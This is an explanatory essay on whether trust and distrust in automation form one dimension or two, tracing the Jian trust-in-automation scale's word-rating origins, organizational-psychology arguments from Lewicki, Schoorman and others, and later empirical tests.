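# Are trust and distrust in automation one dimension or two?

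## What it means for trust and distrust to be one dimension or two

Researchers who study trust in automation look at how people come to trust machines that do work for them, such as autopilots, self-driving cars and chatbots, and what that trust leads people to do. They mostly measure trust with questionnaires, and they disagree about whether the answers show one dimension or two. Distrust is the low end of trust on the one-dimension view, while on the two-dimension view it is a separate attitude, so a person can have a good deal of both toward the same machine.

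Someone might use a chatbot every day to draft letters and summarise articles, but look up every reference it gives because some turned out not to exist. On a trust scale from 1 to 7, a 6 would fit this person's daily use but not the checking, while a 2 would fit only the checking. A 4 would be a compromise, but someone with no opinion might also answer 4. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) discuss nearly the same case, a user who lets a chatbot write poems but double-checks its scientific references, and argue that such a person needs two numbers. Not everyone needs two. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of when people check chatbot answers, 19 participants volunteered that they trust chatbots by default and 31 that they distrust them. One number would probably describe most of those 50 people well enough.

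### Trust, distrust, reliance and calibration

John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that an agent or system will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This is the usual definition, and Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) adopt it in their review of the field, *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. Uncertainty and vulnerability matter here because trust is only needed when something can go wrong.

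Distrust means having negative expectations of a system, such as that it will mislead or cause harm. The dispute is over whether this is anything more than low trust. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, describe low trust as a lack of hope or confidence, and high distrust as wariness and vigilance. In practice, the two are hard to define separately. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit discussions, treats distrust as distinct from the absence of trust, but nearly all the distrust dimensions it lists (unreliability, incompetence, opaqueness, malevolence and so on) are antonyms of its trust dimensions.

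Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it, and it does not always match a person's trust or distrust. A person may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes someone who does not ask a colleague for help because she is busy, with no distrust involved. So the chatbot user's checking does not prove distrust, since an employer might require it.

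Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and how trustworthy the system is.

### From answers to factors

Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they infer it from people's answers to a list of statements, called items. The most widely used questionnaire in the field is the Jian scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has five distrust items ("The system is deceptive") followed by seven trust items ("I am confident in the system"), and people rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

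To get one trust score from all 12 items, a researcher reverse-scores the distrust items by subtracting each answer from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then averages the 12 numbers. Suppose the chatbot user answers 6 to everything. The five distrust answers become 2s and add up to 10, the seven trust answers add up to 42, and the combined score is 52 divided by 12, or 4.33. Suppose a newcomer sees no sign of deception or harm but also has little confidence, and answers 1 to all the distrust items, 2 to four trust items and 3 to the other three. The distrust answers become 7s and add up to 35, the trust answers add up to 17, and the combined score is again 4.33. With separate averages, the chatbot user scores 6 for trust and 6 for distrust, and the newcomer scores 2.4 for trust and 1 for distrust.

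These two people are invented. Evidence on how often real people answer like that usually starts from correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of answers move together across people. It is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one always rises as the other falls. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, pooled 503 completed Jian scales from six experiments in which people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment. After reverse-scoring, the first two distrust items correlated at .76, and two of the trust items, the ninth and tenth on the form, correlated at .90. Correlations across the two groups were much lower, between .46 and .50.

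A factor is an unobserved variable that would explain why answers to several items rise and fall together, and factor analysis is a way of working out how many such variables a set of correlations calls for. The four items above are enough to show the logic. If a single factor lay behind all of them, the correlations across the groups should be around the square root of .76 × .90, which is .83. They are nowhere near that, so one factor does not suffice. Two factors that are themselves correlated would do. Dividing the average cross-group figure, .48, by .83 gives a rough factor correlation of .58, or −.58 if the distrust items keep their original direction. (A real analysis uses all 12 items and estimates everything together.)

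### Four models

The simplest model puts trust and distrust at opposite ends of one line, so more of one always means less of the other. Apart from random error, the two should then correlate at −1, and reverse-scoring loses no information. Jian, Bisantz and Drury had this model in mind when they recommended a single score.

Another model treats trust and distrust as separate dimensions, each running from low to high, and allows them to be correlated. People who trust a system more will tend to distrust it less, with exceptions. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars and found a correlation of −.70 between their average answers to the trust questions and to the distrust questions. The square of that is .49, so the two scores share about half their variation. Part of the remaining half is random error, and only the rest could reflect a second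 dimension.

In a stricter version of the two-dimension model, trust and distrust have a correlation of 0, so knowing how much someone trusts a system would not help predict how much they distrust it. The correlations of −.70 and −.58 are both far from 0. Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, describe the two-dimension model as one on which trust and distrust "can vary independently", but writers who put it this way often mean only that a person could be high on both, which is a far weaker claim than zero correlation.

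Another possibility is that people have one general attitude with two facets. Their overall view of the system affects all 12 answers, but the trust items and the distrust items each also measure something separate, much as pupils differ in general academic ability and also in whether they are better at languages or mathematics. The items can then form two factors while a single total remains a reasonable summary. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports results that would fit this model. The items split into two factors, yet the average of all 12, which the study used as its trust score, was a good predictor of people's intentions to use the system. These results would also fit two correlated dimensions. With only two facets, a general attitude has just one correlation to explain, the one between them, so a model that simply lets the two factors correlate fits the data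 exactly as well. To choose between the models, researchers have to find out whether the facets behave differently.

### Neither trust nor distrust

Someone who has never encountered a system has no grounds to expect either help or harm from it. Most philosophers who write on the subject accept that this is a real state and not a mild form of distrust. D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust*, calls the two attitudes "contraries rather than contradictories", meaning that a person cannot both trust and distrust someone on the same matter but can do neither. For instance, D'Cruz neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues on financial planning. The philosopher Paul Faulkner disagrees, at least about trust that forms the background of a relationship, because losing that kind of trust leaves distrust. D'Cruz replies that this applies to people who lose trust, not to people who never had any.

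Those who favour two dimensions often cite the newcomer, who neither trusts nor distrusts the system, but they sometimes overstate what this example proves. It shows that a low trust score is not enough to establish distrust. However, a defender of the one-dimension model can place the newcomer at the middle of the scale. The daily user who checks references ends up in the middle too, so a single scale cannot distinguish between them. The strongest case against one dimension therefore needs both examples. Even researchers who accept two constructs do not always treat unfamiliarity as neutral. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, for example, counts it as a dimension of distrust.

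### Three separate claims

A paper's conclusion that trust and distrust are "distinct" may mean that the questionnaire items form two factors, that the two attitudes have different causes and effects, or that one person can hold both at once (coexistence). Evidence for one of these claims is often wrongly treated as evidence for the others.

A scale can produce two factors even if people hold only one attitude. The distrust items in the Jian scale are also the negative ones, and Scharowski and Perrig warn that respondents who skim the form or misread negative statements can alone split a scale into two factors. They cite a study in which 10% careless respondents were enough to distort the factors. Even if the two factors are real, a correlation between trust and distrust across people does not show whether anyone is high in both.

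The reverse can happen as well. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, sorted 1,426 survey respondents in China and the United States into six profiles. One profile combined high trust with high perceived risk, which they measured with items such as "The AI is deceptive" and treat as distrust. It held 3.7% of the sample, or about 53 people, against 53.7% with high trust and low risk. A group that small could exist in a population whose answers, taken together, still fit a single factor. (It could also consist partly of people who agree with whatever is put in front of them.)

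For causes and effects to show that trust and distrust are two dimensions, something must change distrust but not trust, or an effect must follow from only one of them. It isn't enough that different things raise and lower trust, because they could all act on a single dimension. Months of good answers might slowly build trust and one invented reference might suddenly lower it, just as a heater and an open window change the same room temperature in opposite directions. Peters and Visser complain that some studies that claim to separate the two attitudes relate both to the same causes, and so don't test this.

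Coexistence also doesn't show whether trust and distrust have different causes. A single cause, such as a month of heavy use, might raise both by producing many good drafts and several false references. Trust and distrust might also have different causes but never coexist. If trust came from accuracy and distrust from doubts about the company, but every accurate system came from a company with a good reputation, nobody would have reason for both. The items might well form one factor in that population too, because the two attitudes would always vary together.

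Whether trust and distrust can coexist also depends on what the person trusts and distrusts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as relatively uncontroversial that nobody can trust and distrust someone about the same matter at the same time. The chatbot user's case fits this rule, because drafting and references are different matters, and so does Scharowski and Perrig's example of a person who trusts ChatGPT to write an email and distrusts it to generate code. A defender of one dimension can accept both cases and draw a separate line from distrust to trust for each task. To answer this, a defender of two dimensions needs examples of people who both trust and distrust a system for the same task. Scharowski and Perrig do point to research on ambivalence, including on smokers who both like and dislike cigarettes. Drawing separate lines also has a weakness. D'Cruz observes that trust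 easily stays within a narrow domain but distrust does not, since a person who misjudges the limits of their own competence in one area becomes suspect in others. If the same holds for chatbots, distrust over references would spread to drafting, and an independent line for each task would not describe it.

### What depends on the answer

Whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two directly affects how researchers should score the scale. Scharowski and colleagues note that some researchers reverse-score the distrust items and report one average, while others report two. According to the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), the original publication does not state a definition of what the scale measures, so researchers cannot use one to settle the choice. If the one-dimension model is right, separate scores are unnecessary and somewhat less precise than a combined score.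 If it is wrong, a design change that raised both trust and distrust could leave the combined score almost unchanged, and a researcher would report that the change had no effect.

The number of dimensions also changes what "well-calibrated" means. With one dimension, trust is well calibrated when it is neither too high nor too low for the system. Peters and Visser point out that with two, the advice that it is "not appropriate to trust" a system becomes ambiguous, because it may mean that people should withhold trust or that they should actively distrust the system. For someone reading a chatbot's list of references, withholding trust might mean using the list less, while distrust would mean looking up each entry.

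## The claim from organizational psychology that they are separate

*Trust and distrust: New relationships and realities* (Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, 1998), an article about relationships at work, popularized the idea that one person can both trust and distrust another. Two earlier works had already separated trust from distrust, but in ways that are hard to reconcile.

### Luhmann, and Sitkin and Roth

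The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued in 1979 that people use both trust and distrust to simplify their dealings with others, because nobody can prepare for everything another person might do. As *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust* (Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki, 2017) explains his argument, someone who trusts stops considering the possibility of bad conduct, while someone who distrusts treats it as likely. A manager who trusts the bookkeeper does not think about theft, while one who distrusts the bookkeeper assumes it will happen and asks for a second signature on every cheque. Either manager can then get on with other work, but distrust takes more effort because every cheque needs the second signature.

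Luhmann also wrote that "trust and distrust can be increased side by side." For example, an organization that audits everyone has built distrust into its routines, and Luhmann thought such routines can lead managers to see their employees as more trustworthy. However, the distrust is in the organization's rules, while the trust is the manager's, so the example does not show one person holding both attitudes. His main argument doesn't settle whether trust and distrust are separate either, because two attitudes that serve the same function through opposite expectations could just as well be two ends of one dimension.

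In 1993, Sim Sitkin and Nancy Roth argued that trust and distrust have different causes. In their account, trust depends on whether an employee does particular tasks reliably, and distrust on whether the employee's values seem to conflict with the organization's. A clerk who files reports late is trusted less with reports, but one who seems to think that rules are for other people is distrusted in everything, because nobody can predict which rule the clerk will break next. Sitkin and Roth also thought that contracts and formal rules can restore trust after someone fails at a particular task, but work badly against distrust and may deepen it by making people feel more distant from each other.

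If Sitkin and Roth are right, distrust has its own cause and remedy, which is a good reason to treat it as a second dimension. But their account makes it harder to explain how trust and distrust can coexist, because distrust that spreads to everything a person does leaves no area in which to trust them. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies therefore needed a kind of distrust that can be limited to some areas.

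### The 1998 argument

In *Trust dynamics and repair* (2017), an interview with the trust researcher Nicole Gillespie, Lewicki recalled that the article came out of four or five months of discussion with McAllister and Bies during a sabbatical. Bies believed most strongly that distrust was a separate attitude. The three defined trust as "confident positive expectations regarding another's conduct" and distrust as "confident negative expectations regarding another's conduct". Because both definitions require confidence, someone who has no idea what to expect has neither attitude.

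The argument that trust and distrust are separate starts from the observation that working relationships have many facets. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, restate it with the example of a person who trusts their spouse to take care of the children but not to drive the sports car, having seen the spouse struggle with a stick shift. Reasons for trust and reasons for distrust both accumulate as two people deal with each other more often, for longer and over a wider range of problems, so a long relationship should contain plenty of both.

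The next premise is that positive and negative attitudes are separable. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies relied on psychological research into ambivalence for this premise, as Scharowski and Perrig later did. Lewicki and colleagues took trust to be about what a person hopes for and distrust to be about what a person fears, and they listed different feelings for each. A person can also have neither hopes nor fears about something, as most people do about a stranger's holiday plans.

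The 1998 article also assumes that people can live with conflicting views of another person, whereas older theories held that they sooner or later settle on one. The article describes working relationships as being in a "quasi-stationary equilibrium", in which people keep balancing the two views.

Lewicki, McAllister and Bies concluded from these premises that trust and distrust of the same person can both be high, and suggested that this might be the most common state in complex working relationships. Their premises don't support that much. A relationship with many facets gives a person reasons to trust in one area and distrust in another, but only the premise about ambivalence could explain why both would be high in the same area, and it rested on research into other attitudes. Lewicki told Gillespie that one reviewer thought the model was built on "a house of cards", and that there was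 no data at the time to argue either way.

### Four combinations of trust and distrust

If trust and distrust can each be low or high, there are four combinations. The 1998 article sets them out in a two-by-two table, with a different kind of behaviour for each.

| Trust | Distrust | What the person expects | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Has no firm reason to expect good or bad treatment | Keeps a casual distance until they know the other person better |
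| High | Low | Expects good treatment and sees few reasons for suspicion | Pursues shared goals and extends the relationship to new areas |
| Low | High | Expects bad treatment and sees little sign of anything better | Avoids depending on the other person, or monitors them closely where that is impossible |
| High | High | Expects good treatment in some areas and bad treatment in others | Builds up the areas that work and limits the other person's access to the rest |

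The combination of low trust and low distrust usually occurs early in a relationship, when people know little about each other, but it can last. Shen, a public relations researcher, gives the example of colleagues who meet only occasionally and have no reason to feel either confident or watchful.

The example for high trust and low distrust is a vegetable stand outside a farmhouse. The farmer leaves customers to pay what they owe, but locks the cash box, bolts it to the stand and puts out only a little produce at a time. This is an odd example because Lewicki and colleagues themselves describe the lock and the bolt as "appropriate measures of distrust", so the farmer seems to have at least a moderate amount of both trust and distrust.

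They cite Paolo Mancini's 1993 field study of journalists and politicians in Italy as a case of high trust combined with high distrust. The journalists built trusting relationships with politicians to get information, then verified it before publishing. This is a better case than the spouse and the sports car, because the journalists' trust and distrust both concern what the politicians tell them. A sceptic could still argue that the two attitudes concern different things, because the journalists trust the politicians to talk to them and distrust the accuracy of what they say.

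### Schoorman, Mayer and Davis's case for one dimension

David Schoorman, Roger Mayer and James Davis made roughly this objection in 2007. In their widely used 1995 model, trust means being willing to make oneself vulnerable to someone, and depends on that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill (2014), in *Trust and distrust: Polar opposites, or independent but co-existing?*, describe the 2007 reply to the 1998 article before testing it.

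Schoorman, Mayer and Davis accept that people hold mixed views of their colleagues. They explain this by saying that trust was always specific to a domain, especially where it depends on ability. Someone may trust a colleague to produce excellent research but not to present well to senior executives. On a scale from 1 to 7, they might rate the colleague 6 for research and 2 for presenting, using the same dimension both times. A second dimension would be necessary only if the 6 for research left something out, such as a fear that the colleague makes up data.

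Lewicki and colleagues come close to conceding this. They write that the proper answer to whether one trusts somebody is "to do what?" rather than yes or no. Once a question names the task, a single number may be enough to answer it. They predict that people with both high trust and high distrust will cultivate some areas and restrict others, but one would expect the same from a person with a high trust score in some areas and a low one in the rest.

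Schoorman, Mayer and Davis also deny that anyone can sustain both high trust and high distrust toward a person in general. They complain that definitions of distrust tend to be definitions of trust reversed. Guo and colleagues, who take the opposing view, supply an example. The sociologist Bernard Barber defined trust in 1983 as an expectation of competent performance and of duty fulfilled, and his definition of distrust differs only by the word "not". Schoorman, Mayer and Davis argue that if trust and distrust are opposites, there is little to gain from treating them as separate constructs.

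This is a strong argument against most of the examples in the 1998 article, but it has two weaknesses. First, a critic can always divide a domain further. If a person seems to both trust and distrust a colleague's research, the critic can say that the trust is about the statistics and the distrust is about the citations. Unless critics define a single domain beforehand, no case could count against them. Second, the critics claim that "a complete lack of trust and distrust are the same thing". That would mean every newcomer without an opinion is distrustful, although a single dimension could place such people in the middle.

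### How defenders of two dimensions reply

Guo and colleagues find three models in the literature, one of which includes that middle position. In the first, which Schoorman, Mayer and Davis hold, distrust is the absence of trust. In the second, trust and distrust are still ends of one dimension but have a neutral or suspicious state between them, so a person can lose trust without coming to distrust. In the third, which Lewicki defends, they are separate dimensions.

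Researchers studying trust must also make three other choices, according to Guo and colleagues. They can treat trust and distrust as simple judgments or as judgments with several facets, such as ability and integrity. They can study one person's view or a group's, and they can study it at one moment or over time. Combined with the three models, these choices give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible positions, and researchers who seem to disagree about trust may simply have taken different ones.

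Guo and colleagues use this scheme to explain how trust and distrust can coexist in a relationship. A company might trust a supplier's integrity but distrust its competence. Its accountants might trust the supplier while its sales team does not. Or the company might begin an alliance with distrust and come to trust its partner later. These cases do occur, but Schoorman, Mayer and Davis could accept all of them, because none requires one person to trust and distrust the same thing at once. The first involves different qualities of the supplier, the second different people, and the third different times.

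A better reply is that trust and distrust have different causes. Guo and colleagues cite the political scientist Russell Hardin, who observed that people use "distrust" mainly for doubts about intentions. Someone who doubts the skill of a well-meaning business partner lacks trust in the partner, while someone who believes a skilled partner means harm distrusts the partner. If this difference is more than a habit of speech, a single score for each task would not capture it. Two people could have equally little confidence in the outcome for reasons that call for different responses, since training might help an unskilled partner but would make a hostile one more dangerous.

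Defenders of two dimensions disagree, however, about which cause goes with which attitude. Sitkin and Roth connect competence with trust. Cho's 2006 research on consumers, which Guo and colleagues also cite as support, found that competence reduced distrust more than it built trust, while benevolence built trust more than it reduced distrust. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from Hardin or from Sitkin and Roth. Cho may have studied a different sort of relationship. But if any pattern of unequal effects counts in favour of two dimensions, the prediction is too loose to support them much.

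Guo and colleagues do suggest a sharper test for others to run, based on the mistakes people make. People who trust tend to miss real betrayals, while people who distrust tend to raise false alarms, seeing betrayals that didn't happen. If trust and distrust are one dimension, moving someone away from trust should make them miss fewer betrayals and raise more false alarms, as long as the evidence stays the same. If they are two dimensions, a person could lose trust without gaining distrust, and so miss fewer betrayals without raising as many false alarms as a single dimension would predict.

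### Do employees report both at once?

Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill directly tested the claim that trust and distrust can coexist. They recruited 64 employees from two local authorities in Britain that were both reorganizing. One, which they call County, had managed the change without compulsory redundancies and had an excellent rating from the government's auditors. The other, District, had made compulsory redundancies and communicated poorly. They chose the two authorities to find plenty of trust at County and plenty of distrust at District.

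Each employee received 49 cards. One read "trusting" and another "distrustful", 12 named feelings and behaviours that the 1998 article associates with trust or distrust, and the other 35 named unrelated emotions, so that nobody would guess the subject. The employees sorted the cards by whether they felt each one about the reorganization, then picked out those they felt strongly, and finally the three they felt most strongly. They then explained their choices in an interview of about an hour.

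In interviews, eight people had different targets in mind for trust and distrust, such as a line manager and the organization as a whole. Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill excluded them because trusting one party and distrusting another does not show whether someone can both trust and distrust the same party. The remaining 56 people divided as follows.

| | Not distrustful | Distrustful to some extent | Strongly distrustful |
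|---|---|---|---|
| **Not trusting** | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| **Trusting to some extent** | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| **Strongly trusting** | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody reported both high trust and high distrust. Twenty-seven people felt at least some trust and 19 felt at least some distrust, so if the two feelings were unrelated, about nine people should have reported both, but only one did. This counts against the suggestion that high trust combined with high distrust is the most common state at work.

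The one exception was a manager at District, who felt both "to some extent". She trusted the organization because it had kept redundancies to a minimum, and distrusted it because it held back information. Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill admit they cannot say which side her case supports. She felt both in the same domain if the whole reorganization counts as one domain, but not if redundancies and communication count as separate ones.

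Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill still conclude that trust and distrust are separate constructs, partly because 11 people felt neither. This doesn't follow, because a single dimension with a neutral middle can also account for those 11, and for everyone else in the table except the manager. Their interviews offer somewhat better support. Distrust often seemed to follow from injustice or dishonesty, and a lack of trust from incompetent leadership, much as Hardin's distinction would suggest. But there were exceptions, and the two explanations came mostly from different people in two very different workplaces.

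The method may also have made coexistence look rarer than it is. One card had to cover a person's feelings about an entire reorganization, and some people may have avoided choosing two cards that seemed contradictory. Asking about overall feelings also favors the view of Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, who deny coexistence in general but allow it across domains. A study that asked about pay, redundancies and communication separately, with ratings of both trust and distrust for each, would have tested both views more fairly.

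The study also casts doubt on the list of feelings in the 1998 article. Vigilance is on that list as a sign of high distrust, but nine of the ten people with high trust and no distrust chose the "vigilant" card. They described vigilance as part of doing their job properly. One technician explained, "I do trust, but I hold a little back just to make sure." According to the list, the 11 people who felt neither trusting nor distrustful should have been passive and without hope, but only one felt passive, and nearly two thirds felt hopeful and confident.

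Other workplace research mostly tests whether measures of trust and distrust are distinct, and it tends to find that they are. Shen found this in a survey of 583 employees, and Lewicki and colleagues report a similar finding by Gillespie from 2003. In her interview with Lewicki, Gillespie also cited a twin study by Reimann, Schilke and Cook (2017), which suggests that a general disposition to trust is partly inherited, while a disposition to distrust has more to do with shared upbringing. That would mean the two dispositions have different causes, although a general outlook on other people is different from an attitude toward one of them. Lewicki said in 2017 that very few studies had looked at trust and distrust together, and that the field still had no good way to measure how they change in relation to each other over time.

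### From colleagues to machines

Harrison McKnight and Norman Chervany, who work on information systems, helped bring the claim into research on technology in 2001. They argued that a person can believe in someone and still keep some distrust as a back-up, and they proposed separate models of trust and distrust. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis objected that the two models are identical apart from the words "trust" and "distrust". "Faith in humanity" in the trust model, for instance, becomes "suspicion of humanity" in the distrust model, and both include the same four beliefs about the other party. Researchers nevertheless went on to measure trust and distrust separately in studies of shopping websites and recommendation software.

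A website still has a seller behind it who may be dishonest, but it is less clear which parts of the original argument apply to an autopilot or a chatbot. The premise about ambivalence probably does, since people can have mixed feelings about objects as well as people. Whether the premise about many facets applies depends on the machine. A chatbot that drafts letters, writes code and gives medical advice gives people many separate reasons to trust and distrust it. A smoke alarm has one job, so little about it could produce the mixed record that the 1998 article describes.

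Intentions are a bigger difficulty. Hardin reserves distrust mainly for those who mean harm, and Sitkin and Roth require a conflict of values. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a program without intentions or values could find it incompetent without distrusting it in either sense. On the Jian scale, this person might give the lowest answer to "The system is deceptive" even if the chatbot had produced many false references. They would then score low on both trust and distrust, like a newcomer who had never used it. Another person with the same experience might take "deceptive" to mean that the output is misleading, and give the highest answer, 7.

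People may believe that a machine has intentions, or they may distrust the company that built it. A user might think that a chatbot gives good answers and also that its developer designed it to keep people talking. But if the user trusts the chatbot and distrusts the developer, the two attitudes have different targets, and Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill would not have counted this user.

The behaviour in the two-by-two table also assumes that the other party can respond. Guo and colleagues note that employees who believe their managers distrust them tend to distrust the managers in return. Monitoring a colleague can therefore damage the relationship, whereas checking a chatbot's references only takes some time. Even among the council employees, vigilance was common in people who reported no distrust. People have still less reason to hold back from checking a machine, which takes no offence,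 so their checking is weaker evidence of distrust.

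## How a study of words led to a single trust score for automation

In February 1998, the year Lewicki, McAllister and Bies published their article, four researchers in industrial engineering at the State University of New York at Buffalo reached the opposite conclusion in a technical report for the US Air Force. The report, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), describes the research behind the Jian scale, which most people know from the 2000 article. The researchers wanted to base a questionnaire on data rather than on a theory of trust. They noticed that earlier researchers had assumed trust and distrust to be opposites without testing it. They also had some reason to doubt the assumption, because one of them, Colin Drury, had helped to find two years earlier that comfort and discomfort in sitting involve different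 factors.

### Rating words

Jian and colleagues began with 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and earlier questionnaires. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics judged whether each word was positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The researchers dropped most of the words that a majority called unrelated in every context. They also dropped words such as "assertion", which some students called positive and others negative. Adding words from the students' own descriptions of trust and distrust brought the total to 96.

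The researchers then recruited 120 people from the university and divided them into six groups. Three groups rated how the words relate to trust: one for trust in general, one for trust between people, and one for trust between people and automated systems. The other three did the same for distrust, so nobody rated the words for both. The seven-point scale ran from "negatively related" to "positively related".

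Each word now had an average trust rating and an average distrust rating, from different people. Across the 96 words, these averages correlated at −.96 for trust in general, −.95 for trust between people and −.95 for trust in automated systems. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites. They wrote that any other factor could explain at most 10% of the variance in the trust ratings (1 − .95² = .0975). In their view, researchers therefore didn't need a separate distrust questionnaire, which made designing a scale much simpler.

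### Why the correlation of −.95 doesn't settle the question

The correlation is between ratings of words, so it doesn't show how trust and distrust go together in people, which is what the dispute is about. Finding that out requires a trust score and a distrust score from each of many people, for a system they have used or at least seen, and Jian and colleagues had no such scores. Someone who trusts every machine and someone who fears them all would probably both say that "deception" goes with distrust and against trust, because both know what the words mean. The 10% is also a share of the differences between words, so it doesn't limit how much people's distrust could vary separately from their trust.

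The answer format made a negative correlation more likely. Someone in a distrust group who read "honesty" could rate it as negatively related to distrust, which is close to calling it an opposite. People could have put "honesty" in the middle of the scale, but the format encouraged them to sort the words into two sides, which is easy when "distrust" is just "trust" with a prefix.

The choice of words probably also strengthened the correlation. Jian and colleagues removed ambiguous words, which may have included words related to both trust and distrust. When words fall into two groups with very different ratings, the correlation across all of them can also be very strong even if there is none within either group. Suppose the answer scale runs from −3 to 3, and half the words average about 2 for trust and −2 for distrust, while the other half average the reverse. If the words scatter randomly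 around those values with a standard deviation of 0.45, the correlation within each half is 0, but across all the words it is −4 / (4 + 0.45²), or −.95. Jian and colleagues report only the correlation for all 96 words together, so readers can't tell how much of it comes from the difference between the two groups.

"Pleasant" and "unpleasant" are also opposites. If people rated how closely 96 words, such as "soothing" and "painful", relate to each, the two sets of average ratings would probably correlate at about −.95. Yet a viewer can find a horror film both very pleasant and very unpleasant, sometimes in the same scene. Similarly, the PANAS, a mood questionnaire that Scharowski and colleagues gave their participants alongside the Jian scale, was designed to measure positive and negative feelings as separate dimensions, even though the names suggest opposites.

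The word study is still some evidence about meaning. Lewicki and colleagues tied trust to hope and distrust to fear. If distrust had its own vocabulary, words such as "wariness" might have been strongly linked to distrust but only weakly to trust. The averages don't show that pattern overall. For automated systems, the two sets of ratings were almost exact mirror images. The only sign of asymmetry came from the ratings about trust between people, where distrust ratings were about a fifth less extreme than trust ratings. Jian and colleagues suggest that people find it unpleasant to think of others in terms of distrust.

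Even researchers who favour two dimensions have misread the −.95 from the study of words. Scharowski and colleagues contrast it with their own correlation of −.70, but theirs is between people's trust and distrust scores after watching a chatbot or a car. Both figures could be right, because two words can be perfect opposites in meaning even if people often feel some of both.

### Eight factors and two clusters

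Jian and colleagues also ran a factor analysis of the ratings, which depends on how the ratings vary between participants and not only on the averages. For this and later steps they focused on 30 words, 15 with strong positive links to trust and 15 with strong negative ones. They found nine factors for trust in general, six for trust between people and eight for trust in automated systems.

Three of the eight factors for automated systems mix positive and negative words. One has "lie", "mistrust", "cheat" and "harm" at one end and "trustworthy", "entrust" and "reliability" at the other, as the one-dimension model predicts. The other five contain only positive or only negative words. "Suspicion", "falsity", "cruel" and "beware" form a factor with no positive counterpart, and "familiarity" forms a factor by itself. The mixed factors explain 41% of the variance and the unmixed ones 38%, so both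 sides of the dispute could cite these results.

The factor analysis is weak evidence for either side. Jian and colleagues kept adding factors until they had explained at least 75% of the variance, which gives little indication of how many dimensions there are. The expert reviewers at the HRI Scale Database call this method non-standard, and Jian and colleagues found the factors hard to interpret. Participants were also still rating words, so a factor could reflect differences in how they understand "loyalty" or "cheat" rather than their attitudes to machines.

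In a final study, 30 people rated how similar the 30 words were, from "totally different" to "almost the same". Ten people rated all 435 possible pairs for each of the three kinds of trust. Jian and colleagues then used cluster analysis, which joins the most similar words first and keeps merging groups until only one is left. For all three kinds of trust, the last two groups to merge were the trust words and the distrust words.

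The two clusters don't show that trust and distrust are separate dimensions, because opposites on a single dimension would also form two clusters. Fifteen words for heat and fifteen for cold would do so, although temperature is one dimension. Jian and colleagues had taken their 30 words from the two extremes, which left few words in between to connect the groups.

### From clusters to 12 statements

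To write questionnaire items, Jian and colleagues divided the two large clusters into smaller ones. Their factor analyses had given 11 to 13 groups for each kind of trust, counting the positive and negative ends of each mixed factor separately, so they aimed for about that many clusters. They ended up with five clusters of distrust words and seven of trust words, and wrote one statement for each.

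| Item | Statement | Words behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system is deceptive | betray, cheat, deception, falsity, lie, misleading, phony |
| 2 | The system behaves in an underhanded manner | sneaky, steal |
| 3 | I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or outputs | distrust, mistrust, suspicion |
| 4 | I am wary of the system | beware |
| 5 | The system's actions will have a harmful or injurious outcome | cruel, harm |
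| 6 | I am confident in the system | assurance, confidence |
| 7 | The system provides security | security |
| 8 | The system has integrity | honor, integrity |
| 9 | The system is dependable | fidelity, loyalty |
| 10 | The system is reliable | friendship, honesty, love, promise, reliability, trustworthy |
| 11 | I can trust the system | entrust |
| 12 | I am familiar with the system | familiarity |

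The reviewers at the HRI Scale Database noticed that these groups seem to match the clusters for trust between people, not those for automated systems. It is more likely that the captions of two figures were swapped, because Jian and colleagues write in the text of the 1998 report that "suspicion" joined both "mistrust" and "distrust" in the ratings for automated systems, as in item 3. Either way, the groups come from the judgments of ten people.

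A more serious problem is how the developers turned the words into statements. According to the same reviewers, the developers didn't explain this step, and it is unclear whether they ever tested the statements. The table shows that the distrust words mostly kept their moral tone, with "sneaky" and "steal" becoming "underhanded", but many of the trust words lost it. "Fidelity" and "loyalty" became "dependable", while "honesty", "friendship" and "love" all ended up under "reliable".

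As a result, the distrust items are mainly about deception, suspicion and harm, while most of the trust items are about whether one can depend on the system. These are no longer opposites as the original words were. Someone who finds a chatbot incompetent but not deceptive can give low answers to both. So even a perfect negative correlation between the words would not show that answers to the statements should be correlated in the same way.

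Item 12 is about "familiarity", a word that some of the seven students had called unrelated to trust. Jian and colleagues kept it because earlier questionnaires had used it. It then formed a group of its own in all three cluster analyses and in two of the three factor analyses. In the third, on trust between people, it shared a factor with "love" and "friendship". Researchers count it as a trust item, although a person can know a system well and distrust it for that reason.

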